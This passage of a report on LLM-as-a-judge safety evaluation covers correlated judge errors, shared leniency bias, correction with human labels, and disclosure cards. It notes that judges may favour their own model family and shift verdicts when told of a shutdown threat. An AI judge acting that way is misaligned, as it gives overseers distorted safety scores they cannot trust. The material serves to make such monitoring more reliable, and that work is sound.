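A panel with judges from several developers protects against the quirks of any one judge, including a preference for its own model family. Each added judge requires one more judgment per item, and the panel helps less the more often its judges make the same mistakes. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on pairs of answers with known preferences. On general questions, the average correlation between the judges' errors was 0.56, which made the three judges equivalent to about 1.4 independent ones.

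On a safety dataset, the correlation was 0.60. Individual judges were right 71 percent of the time on average, but their majority vote was right only 68 percent. Combining six leading models with five small open ones gave evidence equivalent to about 3.1 independent judges instead of 2.0, and raised the majority's accuracy from 67.3 to 71.3 percent. This is encouraging because small models are cheap to run, but the comparison used only 300 pairs.

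*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) found a similar loss from shared errors in a panel of nine models from seven families that judged whether one sentence followed from another. The panel was right 72.0 percent of the time, compared with 71.8 percent for its best member. Better methods of combining the votes recovered at most 11 percent of this loss.

Averaging also doesn't remove a bias that every judge shares, and the correlation doesn't measure it. Suppose the true chance of harm is 40 percent, and nine judges each report a figure that is 10 points too low, plus a random error with a standard deviation of 12 points. If the random errors are independent, averaging reduces their standard deviation to 4 points, and adding more judges would reduce it further, but the average would still centre on 30 percent.

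Majority voting can make a shared bias worse. *Mitigating the Agreeableness Bias in LLM Judge Evaluations*, from the AICET group at the National University of Singapore, had 14 models judge feedback on faulty student programs. They accepted more than 96 percent of the good feedback but caught less than 25 percent of the bad. If each judge independently caught bad feedback 25 percent of the time, a majority (eight or more) would catch it only about 1 percent of the time.

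The group therefore rejected feedback whenever at least four judges objected. This reduced the largest error in its estimates of a model's quality from 14.8 percentage points under majority voting to 2.8. The rule worked because these judges were too lenient, and it would have added false alarms if they had been too strict. An operator needs some human labels to tell whether its judges are too lenient or too strict.

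### Checking against human labels

Human labels can reveal a bias that all the judges share, and they also allow a correction. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend a formula that researchers have long used for imperfect medical tests. If r is the share of answers the judge calls unsafe, h its hit rate and f its false-alarm rate, then

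true share of unsafe answers = (r − f)/(h − f).

If a judge flags 30 percent of answers, with a hit rate of 90 percent and a false-alarm rate of 10 percent, then the true share of unsafe answers is (0.30 − 0.10)/(0.90 − 0.10), or 25 percent.

The hit and false-alarm rates come from a labelled sample, so its size limits the precision of the result. By Lee and colleagues' variance formula, a margin of error of 5 points in this example requires about 270 labelled answers, half harmful and half harmless, even if the judge grades an unlimited number of other answers. Labelling three harmless answers for every harmful one would reduce the total to about 220, because most of the uncertainty comes from the false-alarm rate.

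The sample must come from the same conditions as the real evaluation. Suppose the operator measures those rates with a neutral prompt, but a threat of shutdown then lowers the hit rate to 80 percent and the false-alarm rate to 5 percent. The judge will flag 23.75 percent of the answers, and a correction using the old rates will give an estimate of about 17 percent when the true figure is still 25 percent. The rates may also differ between models if the judge favours a related model. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) advises researchers to justify using one set of rates for several models.

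*From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) shows that errors in human labels carry over into the judge's measured accuracy. If the labellers and the judge both overlook the missing warnings in the bleach answer, the judge's verdict will be counted as correct. Researchers can correct for human error if they know how common it is and if labellers and judges err independently, but independence is doubtful for borderline answers that are hard for both. Labellers should at least not know which model wrote an answer or what its score will be used to decide.

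Labelling takes the most work of the remedies here. In AICET's study, a correction based on five labelled sets of feedback reduced the largest error to 1.2 points, but the labelling took about 200 hours. An operator can spread out the work by having people recheck a small random sample of verdicts each month, much as technicians remeasured a sample of readings in the Gujarat audit reform. The correction applies only to totals, so an operator could learn that a judge misses a fifth of harmful answers but not which ones.

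### What users of LLM judges should disclose

Readers can't check for any of these problems if they know only that "an LLM judge" produced a score. Chehbouni, Medjdoub and colleagues (2026), in *LLJ Cards*, published in September, propose a set of 45 questions for people who use LLM judges, divided among five cards:

- **Context:** the task, its known risks, the intended audience, who is funding the judge's use and the background of the people running it.
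- **Evaluation criteria:** what the judge should measure, how the users chose and validated the criteria, what the criteria miss and whose values they contain.
- **Prototyping:** which models and prompts the users tried, whether they included hard cases, and how they tested validity and reliability.
- **Pipeline:** the judge's family, version, settings and date of access, the full prompt, and how the users calculated the final score.
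- **Evaluation:** how the users checked the scores, the limits of the process, and the harm that a wrong result could cause.

The question about funding helps identify a conflict of interest, and a full prompt would reveal a sentence about shutdown. But none of the 45 questions directly covers whether the judge knew the consequences of its verdict, or how closely it is related to the evaluated model. A reader would have to work these out from the prompt and the model names. Chehbouni and colleagues based the questions on a review of earlier research and don't report testing whether completing the cards improves evaluations.

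*Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* proposes a shorter "Judge Card" that reports the judge's sensitivity to rewritten policies, its response to stricter and more lenient ones, the share of changed verdicts on clear cases, the number of reruns, and the date of the audit. The card also combines the results into a score from 0 to 1, and the judges tested scored from 0.03 to 0.70. The separate figures are more useful than the score because the score's weights are a matter of choice. The card could easily include the results of a stakes test.

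Any such card can go out of date. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) warns that a provider can change a judge without announcing it, or withdraw it mid-study, and recommends reporting the judge's severity as "measured this week". A developer that compares this year's safety scores with last year's should therefore run the current judge on some of last year's transcripts to check that it hasn't become more lenient.
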